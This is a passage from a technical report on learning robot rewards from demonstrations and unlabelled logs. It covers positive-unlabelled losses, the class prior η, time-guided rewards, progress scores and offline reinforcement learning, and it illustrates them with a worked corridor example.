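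An extra assumption removes the ambiguity in η. The weakest one that Bekker and Davis list is irreducibility, which requires that the negative distribution is not itself a mixture containing the positive distribution. The failures implied by η = 0.1 violate this assumption, because they are one-ninth expert behaviour and eight-ninths the failures implied by η = 0.2. Under irreducibility, η is therefore the largest value that passes the test, 0.2. A stronger assumption that is easier to check is that some region contains only positives. The Goal is such a region if no failed episode reaches it.

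Setting η too low matters little when the PU score itself is the reward. An η of 0.1 instead of 0.2 halves the score of every state, which leaves the best policy unchanged. An η that is too low matters more if the learner keeps only steps that score above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the Goal passes at η = 0.2 but fails at η = 0.1. Setting η too high is worse, because the loss then breaks down as described above.

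With images, the learner cannot find the upper limit by taking the smallest ratio, because a single demonstration frame missing from the log makes that ratio zero. Several statistical methods estimate η from samples instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Domain-Unlabeled Data* (Nishimori, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses one of them in a PU classifier that identifies which recordings in a log of several systems were made under the target system's dynamics.

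### Demonstrations are not a random draw

The derivation also assumed that p₊ = p_E. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive example is equally likely to be labelled. Here it means that the demonstrations are a random sample of all the successful behaviour that the log could contain.

Real demonstrations are seldom a random sample of successful behaviour. For example, a laboratory asks its most skilled operator to record them, and the operator does the task quickly and in one preferred way, perhaps on a single afternoon with the objects in convenient places. The unlabelled data also contain slow successes, clumsy ones, and successes by a different method. Bekker and Davis describe this bias with a propensity score, the probability that a positive example with given features receives a label. The learner can correct for the bias if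 the score is known, but for demonstrations it usually isn't.

The damage is visible in the corridor example if one of the two S, S, H, T episodes in the log ends at the Goal instead, as S, S, H, G. The log then has two successes in five episodes, so the true η is 0.4, but one of the successes is slower than anything the expert did.

| | Start | Hall | Goal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_U in the changed log | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
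| True share of visits that belong to a success | 0.375 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
| PU score with η = 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

At the true η of 0.4, η p_E at the Goal is 0.20 and p_U is 0.15, so the unbiased loss has no lower bound even though η is correct. The largest η that keeps the loss bounded below is 0.3, which irreducibility would also give. With this value, the learner ranks the Hall above Start, although Start has the larger share of successful visits. Without the random draw, the learner can get the order of the states wrong as well as their spacing.

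Bekker and Davis also discuss a milder assumption that does preserve the order: the more a positive example resembles a negative one, the less likely it is to have a label. This assumption suits a laboratory that demonstrates only clear-cut successes. It fails in the changed corridor, because the expert passes through Start less often than successful agents generally do, for reasons unrelated to how ambiguous Start is. Researchers are still studying how to test the random-draw assumption and how to do without it, for example in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) and *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026).

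ORIL's demonstrations satisfy the assumption because Żołna and colleagues drew them at random from the successful episodes in existing logs. Their results therefore show how a PU loss performs when the demonstrations are typical successes, but provide little evidence of how it performs when a specialist records the demonstrations separately.

The number of demonstrations limits accuracy too. Kiryo and colleagues show that, for a fixed classifier, the error in the estimated loss shrinks in proportion to η/√n_E + 1/√n_U, where n_E and n_U are the numbers of independent examples in the expert and unlabelled datasets. Adding unlabelled data reduces only the second term. Steps from the same episode are far from independent, so n_E is probably closer to the number of demonstrations than to the number of steps.

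### One value of η for every task

Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, but the correct value can be calculated from how they built their datasets. For the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of mostly locomotion tasks, they counted the top 20% of episodes as positive and moved about one in ten of these to D_E. Out of every 100 episodes, about 2 became demonstrations and 18 of the remaining 98 were positive, so η was about 0.18. For the robot-arm tasks, about 25% of episodes succeeded and one success in sixteen became a demonstration, which gives an η of about 0.24. These figures count every step of a positive episode as positive.

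An η of 0.5 is more than twice as large as either. With a random draw, a state in the Control Suite that only the top episodes reach has a density ratio of about 1/0.18, or 5.4. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 2.7, well above the limit of 1, so the loss has no floor at such states. The loss published by Żołna and colleagues has no clamp, yet the PU version of ORIL did best overall in their comparison, and they made it the default. Augmentation and splitting the log may have kept the network from reducing the loss indefinitely, but their experiments did not vary η and so do not show how much its value matters.

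There is some evidence that a slightly high η can help. Kiryo and colleagues tested their clamped method with η set between 0.8 and 1.2 times its true value. On the handwritten digits, the true value worked best, and underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On the other three datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high worked at least as well as the true one. They attribute this to the clamp acting more often when η is larger, which moves the method further from the unbiased loss that overfits. However, ORIL's error is much larger than 20%, and Kiryo and colleagues measured classification rather than policy quality.

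### A test with a learner that collects its own data

Xu and Denil were the first of the groups discussed here to use a PU loss to learn rewards. They worked in an online setting, where the unlabelled data are the learner's own recent episodes, which GAIL treats as negatives. They kept GAIL's procedure but replaced its discriminator loss with the clamped PU loss.

The experiments used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana with a robot arm, and stacking a red block on a blue one. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received exact positions, so that differences in the results would come from the reward. Walking and lifting had 50 demonstrations each, and stacking had 200.

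- On walking, every method came close to the expert, including the original GAIL.
- On lifting, the original GAIL overfitted from the start and learned nothing. Image augmentation made it work, but the clamped PU version learned faster and came close to the expert.
- On stacking, GAIL with augmentation began to overfit after 10 million steps. The clamped PU version did not reach the best possible performance but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

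The team also tested the discriminators during the lifting task on held-out expert and failed episodes. Both classified nearly all the failures correctly. GAIL's discriminator continued to classify its training demonstrations as successes, but it classified fewer and fewer of the held-out expert states as successes as training continued. The PU discriminator classified 100% of both the training demonstrations and the held-out expert states as successes throughout. This is the clearest evidence in their paper that the PU loss reduces memorisation, since both discriminators had the same demonstrations and augmentation.

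In a harder version of the lifting task, the surrounding blocks had one shape in the demonstrations and another in the learner's environment, so a discriminator could perfectly distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's data using the blocks alone. The PU version again did better than GAIL. This suggests that PU losses may help when logs are recorded under different conditions from the demonstrations, though the result covers only one task and one kind of difference.

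Xu and Denil's tests of η are less reassuring. On lifting, a low value made the discriminator call everything a failure, a high value made it call everything a success, much as in the corridor at η = 0.5, and the best policy came from η = 0.5. They chose a separate value for each task by search, settling on 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. If η measured the share of successes in the learner's recent data, it should be highest for walking, which every method mastered, and lowest for stacking, which none of these methods fully solved, but the chosen values run in the opposite order. η seems to work as a general control on how lenient the discriminator is, and Xu and Denil say that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

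They also report that by the end of training, the share of the learner's states that the discriminator classified as successes matched η, which they take as a sign that the discriminator was working correctly. This is weak evidence that η was right, because the best PU scores average to η over the unlabelled data whether or not η is the true share.

The share of successes is fixed in an offline log, unlike online, so a single η can be right throughout training. But searching for a good η means training a policy with each candidate value and running it to test its performance. An offline learner cannot run the policies, so it has to rely on an estimate or on someone's knowledge of the log.

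Xu and Denil also used the PU discriminator when people had scored some episodes. A reward model trained on those scores can be badly wrong on other states, and a policy will exploit the errors. In one example, the robot arm dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the reward model still predicted a high reward. They trained a PU discriminator with the scored states as positives and the learner's states as unlabelled data, and set the reward to zero wherever the discriminator classified a state as unlike the scored ones. With this change, the policy performed about as well on lifting as one trained on the true reward. The method requires reward labels, so it does not apply to a log without them.

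### Choosing what to clone

A PU classifier can also be useful without producing a reward. If it recognises the expert's behaviour, it can filter out the bad parts of the log before behavioural cloning or give them less weight.

Weighting works in the corridor if the classifier takes actions as well as states as input. In the log, people in the Hall entered the Trap three times, entered the Goal once and waited once. With η = 0.2, the PU score is 1 for entering the Goal and 0 for the other two actions, so a policy cloned with these weights always enters the Goal from the Hall. If the weights depended only on the state, every action recorded in the Hall would have the same weight, and the policy would still enter the Trap 60% of the time.

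Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, found that a classifier given raw states and actions together made almost no use of the actions, because the states had far more dimensions. They had to compress the state first.

Their method filters whole episodes, starting from a set of expert examples that is typically 0.1% to 0.4% of the size of the log. It avoids η altogether by making its own negatives, pairing a state from one place in the data with an action from another, or with a random one. It then goes through these steps:

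1. Train several classifiers to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the mismatched ones.
2. Average each classifier's scores over every episode in the log.
3. Set a threshold at a dip in the histogram of these averages, and accept the episodes that a majority of the classifiers place above it.
4. Use the accepted episodes as the new positive set and repeat, until fewer than 2% of the episodes change sides.

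The last stage is ordinary behavioural cloning on the accepted episodes. The method never treats the log as a set of negatives, so it never labels a success in the log as bad. Averaging over an episode also helps, because single steps are hard to judge and one policy usually produces the whole episode.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on mixed recordings from a three-fingered robot, real and simulated, and from two simulated walking bodies. On average, the filter sorted 99.6% of episodes correctly, compared with 89.7% for the unbiased PU loss and 88.3% for the clamped one, both used with the same averaging, threshold and voting. The gap was widest for lifting a cube with the real robot, where the filter scored 99.2%, the unbiased loss 69.4% and the clamped loss 64.8%. Clamping gave no overall advantage here, so it may not always help.

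They also compared policies. The table adds up normalised scores over the twelve mixed datasets.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| Cloning the episodes that the PU filter accepts | 9.76 |
| Discriminator-weighted cloning | 8.70 |
| Implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, with the recorded rewards | 7.06 |
| Cloning everything | 5.55 |

Discriminator-weighted cloning, which Xu, Zhan, Yin and Qin proposed in 2022, trains a discriminator together with the cloned policy and uses it to pick out the expert-quality data. Wang and colleagues note that its weighting resembles the classical PU methods, and they attribute its weaker results on the lifting task to the difficulty those methods also have with complicated data. Their own filtering method was not the best on every task. It scored 0.83 on pushing a cube with the real robot, while cloning the half of the episodes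 with the highest rewards scored 0.85.

These results come from favourable logs, since a large part of the robot data came from a skilled policy and so included many complete expert episodes. For the robot tasks, Wang and colleagues also chose the initial expert examples by taking the episodes with the highest returns, which requires rewards that are unavailable in this setting. Their filter is meant to identify data from one particular expert, so in some of the datasets the correct result was to reject a second expert who performed equally well in a different style.

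Such a filter also accepts or rejects whole episodes. In the corridor, it would keep S, H, G, G and discard S, H, T, T, including the sensible first move from Start to the Hall. As Wang and colleagues say, cloning the remaining episodes cannot do better than the expert. If the log contained good behaviour only in fragments, the filter would keep little.

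## Time-guided rewards

A filter that accepts or rejects whole episodes cannot identify when an episode succeeds. The discriminators and PU losses above don't identify this moment in the demonstrations either, because they treat every expert step as positive. In a demonstration of a robot arm putting an object into a box, the arm spends most of its time approaching and carrying, and failed attempts contain much the same movements. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore treat only the late expert steps as good, because a successful episode usually shows success near its end.

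### A cut-off at t₀

Their time-guided reward (TGR) labels expert steps 0 up to a time t₀ and 1 afterwards, and labels all unlabelled steps 0. Every demonstration has the same t₀. A classifier R learns from these labels by minimising a loss with three terms:

L = E over D_E up to t₀ of [ −log(1 − R) ] + E over D_E after t₀ of [ −log R ] + E over D_U of [ −log(1 − R) ]

Let p_early and p_late be the state frequencies in the two parts of the demonstrations. The calculation that gave the plain discriminator's best score now gives

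R*(s) = p_late(s) / (p_late(s) + p_early(s) + p_U(s))

In the corridor, with the single demonstration S, H, G, G, the best scores are:

| | Start | Hall | Goal | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discriminator | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0 |
| TGR, t₀ = 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0 |
| TGR, t₀ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| TGR, t₀ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

The true reward is 1 at the Goal and 0 elsewhere, so t₀ = 2 nearly recovers it. It also removes the incentive to wait that the plain discriminator created. Waiting in the Hall now earns nothing, while going to the Goal earns 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.91 = 1.64.

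With no time limit, cutting one step too early (t₀ = 1) makes loitering the better choice again, because waiting in the Hall forever earns 2.63 and going to the Goal earns 1.57. Cutting one step too late does less harm here. It turns one of the expert's two Goal steps into a negative example, which lowers the Goal's score but doesn't change the best policy.

### What the cut-off corrects and what it leaves

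Flat labels mark every expert step as good, so the steps before the task is solved are false positives. Time-guided rewards (TGR) remove these false positives. They are common in the robot-arm recordings that Konyushkova and colleagues used, where an episode stops 20 steps after success or at step 400. If a demonstration solves the task at step 200, flat labels are wrong for about 200 of its 220 steps.

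The false negatives remain, since every success in the log gets the label 0, but they distort the reward less than they do with the plain discriminator. Suppose again that four of the five unlabelled corridor episodes are S, H, G, G and the fifth is S, H, T, T. The plain discriminator scores the Goal 0.56 and the Hall 0.50, while TGR with t₀ = 2 scores them 0.71 and 0. Even if every logged episode were a success like the demonstration, TGR would score the Goal 0.67 and the Hall 0, because it also contrasts the expert's late steps with the expert's own early ones.

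That contrast should also make irrelevant features less useful to the classifier. If the demonstrations are brighter than the log, brightness alone no longer identifies the positive examples, because the early expert frames are just as bright and have label 0. TRAIL also uses early frames, but it stops the discriminator from distinguishing the demonstrations from the log on those frames, whereas TGR adds the expert's early frames to the negatives.

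### Tasks that fit the heuristic

TGR suits tasks with one recognisable end state, such as an object in a box or a banana on top of a block. The demonstrations must also reach that state at about the same time, because they all share one t₀. Suppose the corridor had a second demonstration, S, S, H, G, by an expert who waited once at Start. With t₀ = 2, the Hall is an early state in one demonstration and a late state in the other, so its score rises from 0 to 0.31. Going from the Hall to the Goal is then worth 1.59 and waiting in the Hall forever is worth 1.56, so the reward gives little incentive to finish the task. For recordings that stop soon after success, counting back from the end of each episode would work better than a shared t₀.

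Locomotion has no end state. A good runner repeats the same cycle of positions before and after t₀, so p_early and p_late are both roughly p_E, and the best score becomes w / (1 + 2w), where w is the density ratio. This score ranks states in the same order as the plain discriminator does, but never exceeds one half. The cut-off therefore doesn't help TGR on such a task, and TGR labels good running as bad for the first t₀ steps.

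TGR is less suited to requirements that hold throughout an episode. If a robot must carry a full glass across a room without spilling, TGR gives careful and careless early steps the same label, 0. The demonstrations contain evidence that the expert was careful, but TGR discards the evidence from before t₀. Jarboui and Perchet, whose own method did better than TGR on several simulated control tasks, also object that TGR keeps its cost fixed during policy training.

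### Two models that relabel each other's data

Konyushkova and colleagues also proposed a way to refine the labels, called TGR-i, where i is the number of rounds. It works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations and the log at random into halves A and B.
2. Train one reward model on the A halves and another on the B halves, using the TGR labels.
3. Score every step in B with the model trained on A, and every step in A with the model trained on B.
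4. Train two new models with these scores, which lie between 0 and 1, in place of the old labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times.

Like ORIL's split of the log, this split guards against memorised labels. If a model relabelled the half it was trained on, it would only repeat the 0 it had memorised for a success labelled 0. The model trained on the other half can give that success a high score, which the next model then learns from. Unlike ORIL, TGR-i also splits the demonstrations and replaces their labels, so t₀ directly sets the labels only in the first round.

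Refinement adds no new information about the task. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model reproduces the scores it receives, so in the corridor, where each state could have its own score, the two models would only exchange scores. Any improvement must come from how a network generalises between similar images. If successes are common in both halves of the log, both models learn to score them too low, and exchanging scores won't correct that.

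### Results on the robot arm

The experiments used the same four simulated robot-arm tasks as ORIL: putting an object into a box, insertion, sliding and banana stacking. The learner saw 64 × 64 pixel images from two cameras and the arm's joint readings. Half of each task's episodes, including 181 to 371 demonstrations, were available for reward learning. The team trained every policy three times with different random seeds.

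A policy cloned from the demonstrations scored between one third and two thirds as high as one trained on the true rewards. ORIL improved significantly on cloning. TGR-i was among the best methods on all four tasks and in several cases came close to the policy trained on the true rewards. With only three seeds, these results are stronger evidence that both learned rewards beat cloning than that TGR-i beats ORIL.

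The comparison also used supervision beyond the demonstrations. To choose t₀, the learning rate, the batch size and ORIL's type of regularisation, the team drew episodes from the log and labelled every step as a success or a failure. There were 89 episodes for the box task, 101 for insertion, 76 for sliding and 59 for banana stacking. The team kept the reward models that scored best on these episodes by three measures of classification quality, and the published curves show the best of those. A laboratory without step labels could not choose its settings this way.

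Refinement makes the initial choice of settings less important. Konyushkova and colleagues followed six reward models with different settings through several rounds of refinement. The best policies changed little, but the gap between the best and the worst narrowed.

### Labels for steps or for episodes

A demonstration serves as a label for a whole episode, indicating that success occurs but not when. Konyushkova and colleagues compared using these episode labels with having a person label each step, which is more laborious. They used 28, 16, 19 and 47 demonstrations with step labels for the four tasks.

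A reward model trained on those demonstrations alone gave uneven results and sometimes failed to match cloning. Adding the unlabelled log to its training data, with every step labelled 0, brought the policies close to the one trained on true rewards. Annotating up to eight times as many steps improved the model trained without the log, though seldom to the level of the model trained with it, which improved little with the extra labels. The log therefore helped more than extra annotation, even though its 0 labels were wrong wherever it contained a success.

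TGR-i and the model that combined step labels with the log both produced high-scoring policies. From this, Konyushkova and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but could help to match the performance with only 20 to 50. The rule comes from one simulated arm and four tasks with clear end states. It also leaves out the validation episodes, which outnumbered the step-labelled training demonstrations on every task. With those episodes included, TGR-i saved less annotation than the rule suggests.

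More recent evidence suggests that whether to label short windows or whole episodes depends on how the learner uses the labels. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) computed quality labels from simulator records for 5,000 human demonstrations, either for windows of 10 frames or for whole episodes, in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. They used the labels to pretrain three models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. When they discarded the lower-rated half of the data, window labels worked better in four of six comparisons, with one tie. When they kept all the data and gave the model a quality rating as an extra input, episode labels worked better in five of six.

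### From a cut-off to a measure of progress

Most later methods replace the single cut-off with a score that rises gradually as the task advances. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most common way to label data automatically is to treat later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion. This assumes that every step improves on the one before, which is a stronger assumption than TGR's that success comes after t₀. Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is uneven. It can plateau for a long time during careful alignment and jump suddenly when a subgoal is completed.

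*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on pairs of frames from the same demonstration. For frames u and v in a demonstration of T frames, the network learns to predict (v − u)/(T − 1). This value is negative when the later frame comes first, so reversed pairs provide examples of going backwards without recordings of failure. The reward for a step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it. An agent waiting in the corridor's Hall would see the same frame before and after a step and should earn about 0, so this reward also discourages loitering.

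The method came close to perfect success on nine of ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. However, the learner also practised online for 200,000 steps per task and received a signal when it succeeded, so the result doesn't directly apply to learning from a fixed log. The method also has trouble with back-and-forth movements. For example, a hand may look the same when it reaches for a drawer, four steps from the end, as when it withdraws, one step from the end. A network that sees only single frames then predicts the average, 2.5 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network a short history of frames.

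Demonstrations of different lengths also cause problems for gradual scores. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that, in T-shirt folding, labels based on elapsed time could give the same fully flattened shirt any value from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. Their method, *SARM*, has people mark where each subtask begins and ends. Each subtask then covers a fixed range of the score, in proportion to its average share of the time, and the score rises evenly within that range. The team used the learned score to weight demonstrations for cloning. The resulting policy folded a flattened shirt 83% of the time and a crumpled one 67% of the time, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary cloning. This method brings back human annotation, though marking a few boundaries takes less work than labelling every step. *Grana* (2026) also divides tasks into subtasks. Its model identifies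 the unfinished subtask, predicts progress within it and combines the results. These predictions improved offline reinforcement learning without reward labels for the target tasks.

These changes refine the labels inside demonstrations, but the log still has to be labelled. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives frame t of an expert episode the score t/T and gives failed episodes no score, because progress in a failed attempt can rise and fall. Instead, the model learns from failures by predicting which of two episodes does the task better. This avoids treating every moment of a failed attempt as worthless. But *Robometer* uses recordings already known to be failures. In a log of unknown quality, always preferring the demonstration to the logged episode would again mislabel successes, now for whole episodes rather than single frames.

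Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, have people judge whether each episode succeeded, which avoids false negatives. Every step before the end of the episode then gets a reward of −1, and failure adds a large penalty. In a successful episode, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left, so a slow success is worth less than a quick one. Training with this reward, together with new practice and human corrections on real robots, more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the team's hardest tasks. Judging each episode once takes far less work than labelling every step, but the learner described in this report has no such judgements for D_U.

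Zhang and colleagues warn that a progress score can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately. *RARM* (2026) notes that existing models can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong. Yan and colleagues had people mark the unproductive parts of 50 demonstrations and compared these judgements with two automatic scores. The first score, based on the object's progress and the gripper's distance from the object, had a rank correlation of 0.61. The second, which treated approaching and handling the object as separate phases, had a correlation of 0.53. The second score still raised average success for all three robot models when it was used as an episode-level rating.

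## Labelling the logs and training a policy offline

A reward model only scores states. To get a policy, the learner has to label the recorded steps with these scores and then run a reinforcement learning algorithm that works from a fixed log. The choice of algorithm matters because some tolerate errors in a learned reward and others fail completely.

### From scores to a policy

ORIL and TGR both go through three stages:

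1. Train the reward model on D_E and D_U.
2. Score every stored step, in the demonstrations as well as the log, and save the score as that step's reward.
3. Run offline reinforcement learning on all the data, as if the rewards were real.

ORIL rewards each step with the score of the state it leads to, as in the corridor. With the plain discriminator's scores, the logged success S, H, G, G gets rewards of 0.45, 0.83 and 0.83, and the failure S, H, T, T gets 0.45, 0 and 0. The failed episode's sensible first move, from S to H, therefore gets the same reward as it does in the successful episode.

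Żołna and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, but found that training the reward model first worked about as well. The policy does not influence the reward in either case.

### Overrated actions

Most reinforcement learning algorithms of this kind train a second network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and then continuing with the current policy. For each stored step from s to s′, training moves the critic's estimate towards

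r + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the current policy would take in s′)

The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but the policy chooses a′, which may be an action nobody took in s′. The critic's estimate for such an action is a guess. An online learner would correct it by trying the action, but an offline learner can't.

Suppose that the agent in the corridor could also walk back from the Hall to Start, but never does so in the recordings. Under the true reward, this action is worth 1.15 if the agent then takes the quickest route to the Goal. If the critic's estimate is 3 instead, a policy that picks the highest value will choose to walk back. The estimate for waiting in the Hall then rises to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is more than the 1.8 for entering the Goal, so the error about an unseen action also reverses the order of two actions that are in the log.

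In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) ran D4PG, a standard algorithm that pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values, on fixed logs. It scored 939 out of 1,000 on a simple walking task but only 1 on a running humanoid, which has many more joints to control. Cloning the log scored 382 on the humanoid task. They suggest that standard algorithms can work offline when the log covers most of the possible states and actions.

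### Cloning only the better actions

Critic-regularised regression (CRR), the method that Wang and colleagues proposed and that ORIL uses, trains the policy only on stored actions. It chooses the policy that maximises

E over the log of [ f(s, a) · log π(a|s) ]

With f = 1, this is ordinary behaviour cloning. CRR instead bases f on the advantage A(s, a), which is Q(s, a) minus the average Q of actions sampled from the current policy. The binary version sets f to 1 when the advantage is positive and to 0 otherwise. The exponential version sets f to exp(A/τ), which gives worse actions less weight without dropping them. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weight falls as the advantage decreases.

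In the corridor example, the initial policy copies the action proportions in all six episodes, and the reward is the true one. In the Hall, entering the Goal is worth 1.80, waiting 0.55 and entering the Trap 0, and the policy's average is 0.69, so the binary filter keeps only the two recorded moves into the Goal. At Start, entering the Hall is worth 0.55 and waiting 0.40, with an average of 0.50, so the filter keeps the moves into the Hall, including those from failed episodes. Cloning the moves it keeps gives the expert's route. The exponential version with τ = 1 changes the policy less. It raises the probability of entering the Goal from the Hall from 33% to 72% and leaves an 18% probability of entering the Trap.

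Some related methods calculate the advantage from recorded returns instead of a critic, so they can favour actions that were merely lucky. Wang and colleagues give an example with two levers. One gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the other always gives 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first. A method that weights actions exponentially by their recorded returns favours the first lever at any temperature, because its lucky pulls return more than 0.9. An accurate critic would average the first lever's returns and rate the second lever higher.

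Which version of the filter works better depends on the task. On the running humanoid, the binary filter kept only 10% to 12% of the stored actions and scored 412, while the exponential filter scored 586. The binary filter did better on several simple tasks, where a few good actions are enough to learn from.

CRR reduces overestimation but doesn't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues found that, as training continues, the critic increasingly overrates inferior stored actions relative to the policy's own, so the filter lets more of them through. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) later added a second critic to CRR and used the lower of the two estimates. Without this change, the improved version performed 20.8% worse.

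### ORIL's results

Żołna and colleagues compared ORIL with cloning, with CRR on flat rewards, and with CRR on the true rewards, which serves as an upper limit. They trained each method with three random seeds and averaged its return over the second half of training, rather than picking the best moment of each run. On the robot-arm tasks, a policy earns 1 for each step, out of 400, at which the task counts as solved.

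| Method | Slide | Banana stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| CRR with flat rewards | 58 | 208 |
| ORIL, plain discriminator | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| ORIL with the PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| CRR with the true rewards | 312 | 300 |

The PU version beat both kinds of cloning on all four robot-arm tasks. The paper describes it as coming close to the upper limit, which is fair for banana stacking, where it reached 86% of the limit, but generous for Slide, where it reached 69%. How the reward was learned made a large difference. On Slide, the plain discriminator did slightly worse than cloning the demonstrations, and flat rewards did worse than cloning everything. TRAIL had the highest average on Slide, but its lead over the PU version was smaller than the spread between seeds, and it did badly on banana stacking.

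ORIL did best on five of the nine Control Suite tasks, roughly tied with cloning all the data on three, and lost on one, peg insertion. Cloning only the demonstrations usually scored below 200 out of 1,000, since most of these tasks had fewer than ten demonstrations.

Three further experiments varied the data:

- **More unlabelled episodes.** ORIL improved steadily as the log grew. On the insertion task, with the same 189 demonstrations throughout, it eventually reached expert level. Cloning everything gained less and sometimes got worse.
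- **Worse unlabelled episodes.** Doubling the log with episodes from weak policies left ORIL's score on a walking task almost unchanged (829 before and 836 after) and raised it from 406 to 446 on a task with a robotic finger. It fell from 518 to 448 on a swimming task and from 349 to 254 on the running humanoid. Even so, ORIL stayed ahead of cloning everything on all four tasks.
- **Different numbers of demonstrations.** The main Control Suite experiments used about 10% of the good episodes as demonstrations. ORIL scored about the same with 10%, 25% or all of them. Cloning the demonstrations improved as their number grew, but never caught up.

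These results depend on the true rewards, which Żołna and colleagues used to decide which episodes could become demonstrations and then discarded. A real laboratory would lack these rewards, so a person would need to choose or record the demonstrations.

The paper also describes the robot-arm data inconsistently. A 25% success rate and a one-in-sixteen chance of selection should produce about 125 demonstrations from 8,000 episodes, but the paper lists 161 for the box task, 189 each for insertion and Slide, and 298 for banana stacking. These counts imply success rates of 32%, 38%, 38% and 60%, which are too far from 25% to be explained by chance. If the counts are right, the class prior η was between 0.31 and 0.58, not the 0.24 implied by a 25% success rate, so ORIL's setting of 0.5 was less wrong than it seems. A 60% success rate would also help explain why cloning everything worked so well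 on banana stacking.

### Which learners tolerate a flawed reward

Konyushkova and colleagues tested how much the policy algorithm matters by training CRR and D4PG on the same four robot-arm tasks. With the true rewards, CRR did better, but D4PG reached reasonable scores on two tasks and scored above zero on the others. With a learned reward, CRR still scored fairly well on every task, but D4PG failed completely.

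They suggest that CRR is more robust because it uses the reward only to train the critic, while the policy learns by a form of cloning. An error in the reward can make CRR clone the wrong stored action, but it can't directly push the policy towards an action that isn't in the log. The result also helps explain why GAIL failed when Żołna and colleagues ran it on a log, since they trained the policy with D4PG. Konyushkova and colleagues point out that D4PG with a simple learned classifier as its reward is very similar to an offline version of GAIL.

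Because CRR tolerates errors, a reward model's accuracy only roughly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. Konyushkova and colleagues compared policy returns with the three measures of classification quality they used to choose reward models. The measures correlated with the returns, and very high scores reliably indicated good policies. At lower scores, it was hard to predict which model would give the best policy. On the insertion task, some reward models with low scores still produced useful policies.

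### Waiting in the Hall or going on

Under the plain discriminator's reward, waiting in the Hall forever earns more than finishing the task. The same comparison works for the other rewards. With no time limit, waiting earns r(Hall) / (1 − 0.8), or 5 r(Hall). Moving to the Goal and staying there for the second step, which ends the task, earns r(Goal) + 0.8 r(Goal), or 1.8 r(Goal). So the best policy moves to the Goal only if the Goal's reward is more than about 2.8 times the Hall's.

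| Reward | Waiting forever | Going on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1.80 | Go |
| Plain discriminator | 2.27 | 1.50 | Wait |
| PU loss, η = 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.80 | Go |
| TGR, t₀ = 2 | 0 | 1.64 | Go |
| TGR, t₀ = 1 | 2.63 | 1.57 | Wait |

All five rewards score the Goal above the Hall, so the order of the scores doesn't determine the choice. The plain discriminator and the PU loss even rank all four states identically but lead to opposite policies.

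CRR does not prevent this, because one logged episode includes a wait in the Hall. With the plain discriminator's scores, the binary filter first keeps both waiting and entering the Goal, again starting from the proportions in the recordings. Under the resulting policy, the Hall is worth 1.57 on average, more than the 1.50 for entering the Goal, so in the next round the filter drops the moves into the Goal and keeps only the wait.

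Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe this problem in online imitation learning. Algorithms usually assign zero reward after an episode ends, so if every earlier step earns a positive reward, the agent can collect more by not finishing. A common reward of this kind is −log(1 − D), where D is near 1 for expert-like steps. Another common choice, log D, is always negative, which encourages the agent to end the episode early.

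The example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second state to the first once before finishing. With γ = 0.99, this detour earns less than the expert's route only if the reward for the expert's first step is less than about 2% of the reward for its last step. With the best discriminator, the first step's reward is about 63% of the last step's, so the detour earns more.

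The transformation matters as well as the discriminator. If the discriminator stays the same but the corridor's reward is −log(1 − R*) instead of R*, waiting earns 3.03 and going on earns 3.23, so the agent goes on, but the margin is small.

Kostrikov and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block quickly. With the reward −log(1 − D), the learner failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. They fixed this by adding an explicit "ended" state to the recordings and learning a reward for it too, so that the discriminator can detect that the expert's episodes end there. In the corridor, adding one such step to each of the two successful episodes gives the ended state a score of 0.81. Going on is then worth 4.04, including the reward for staying in the ended state forever, and waiting is worth 2.06.

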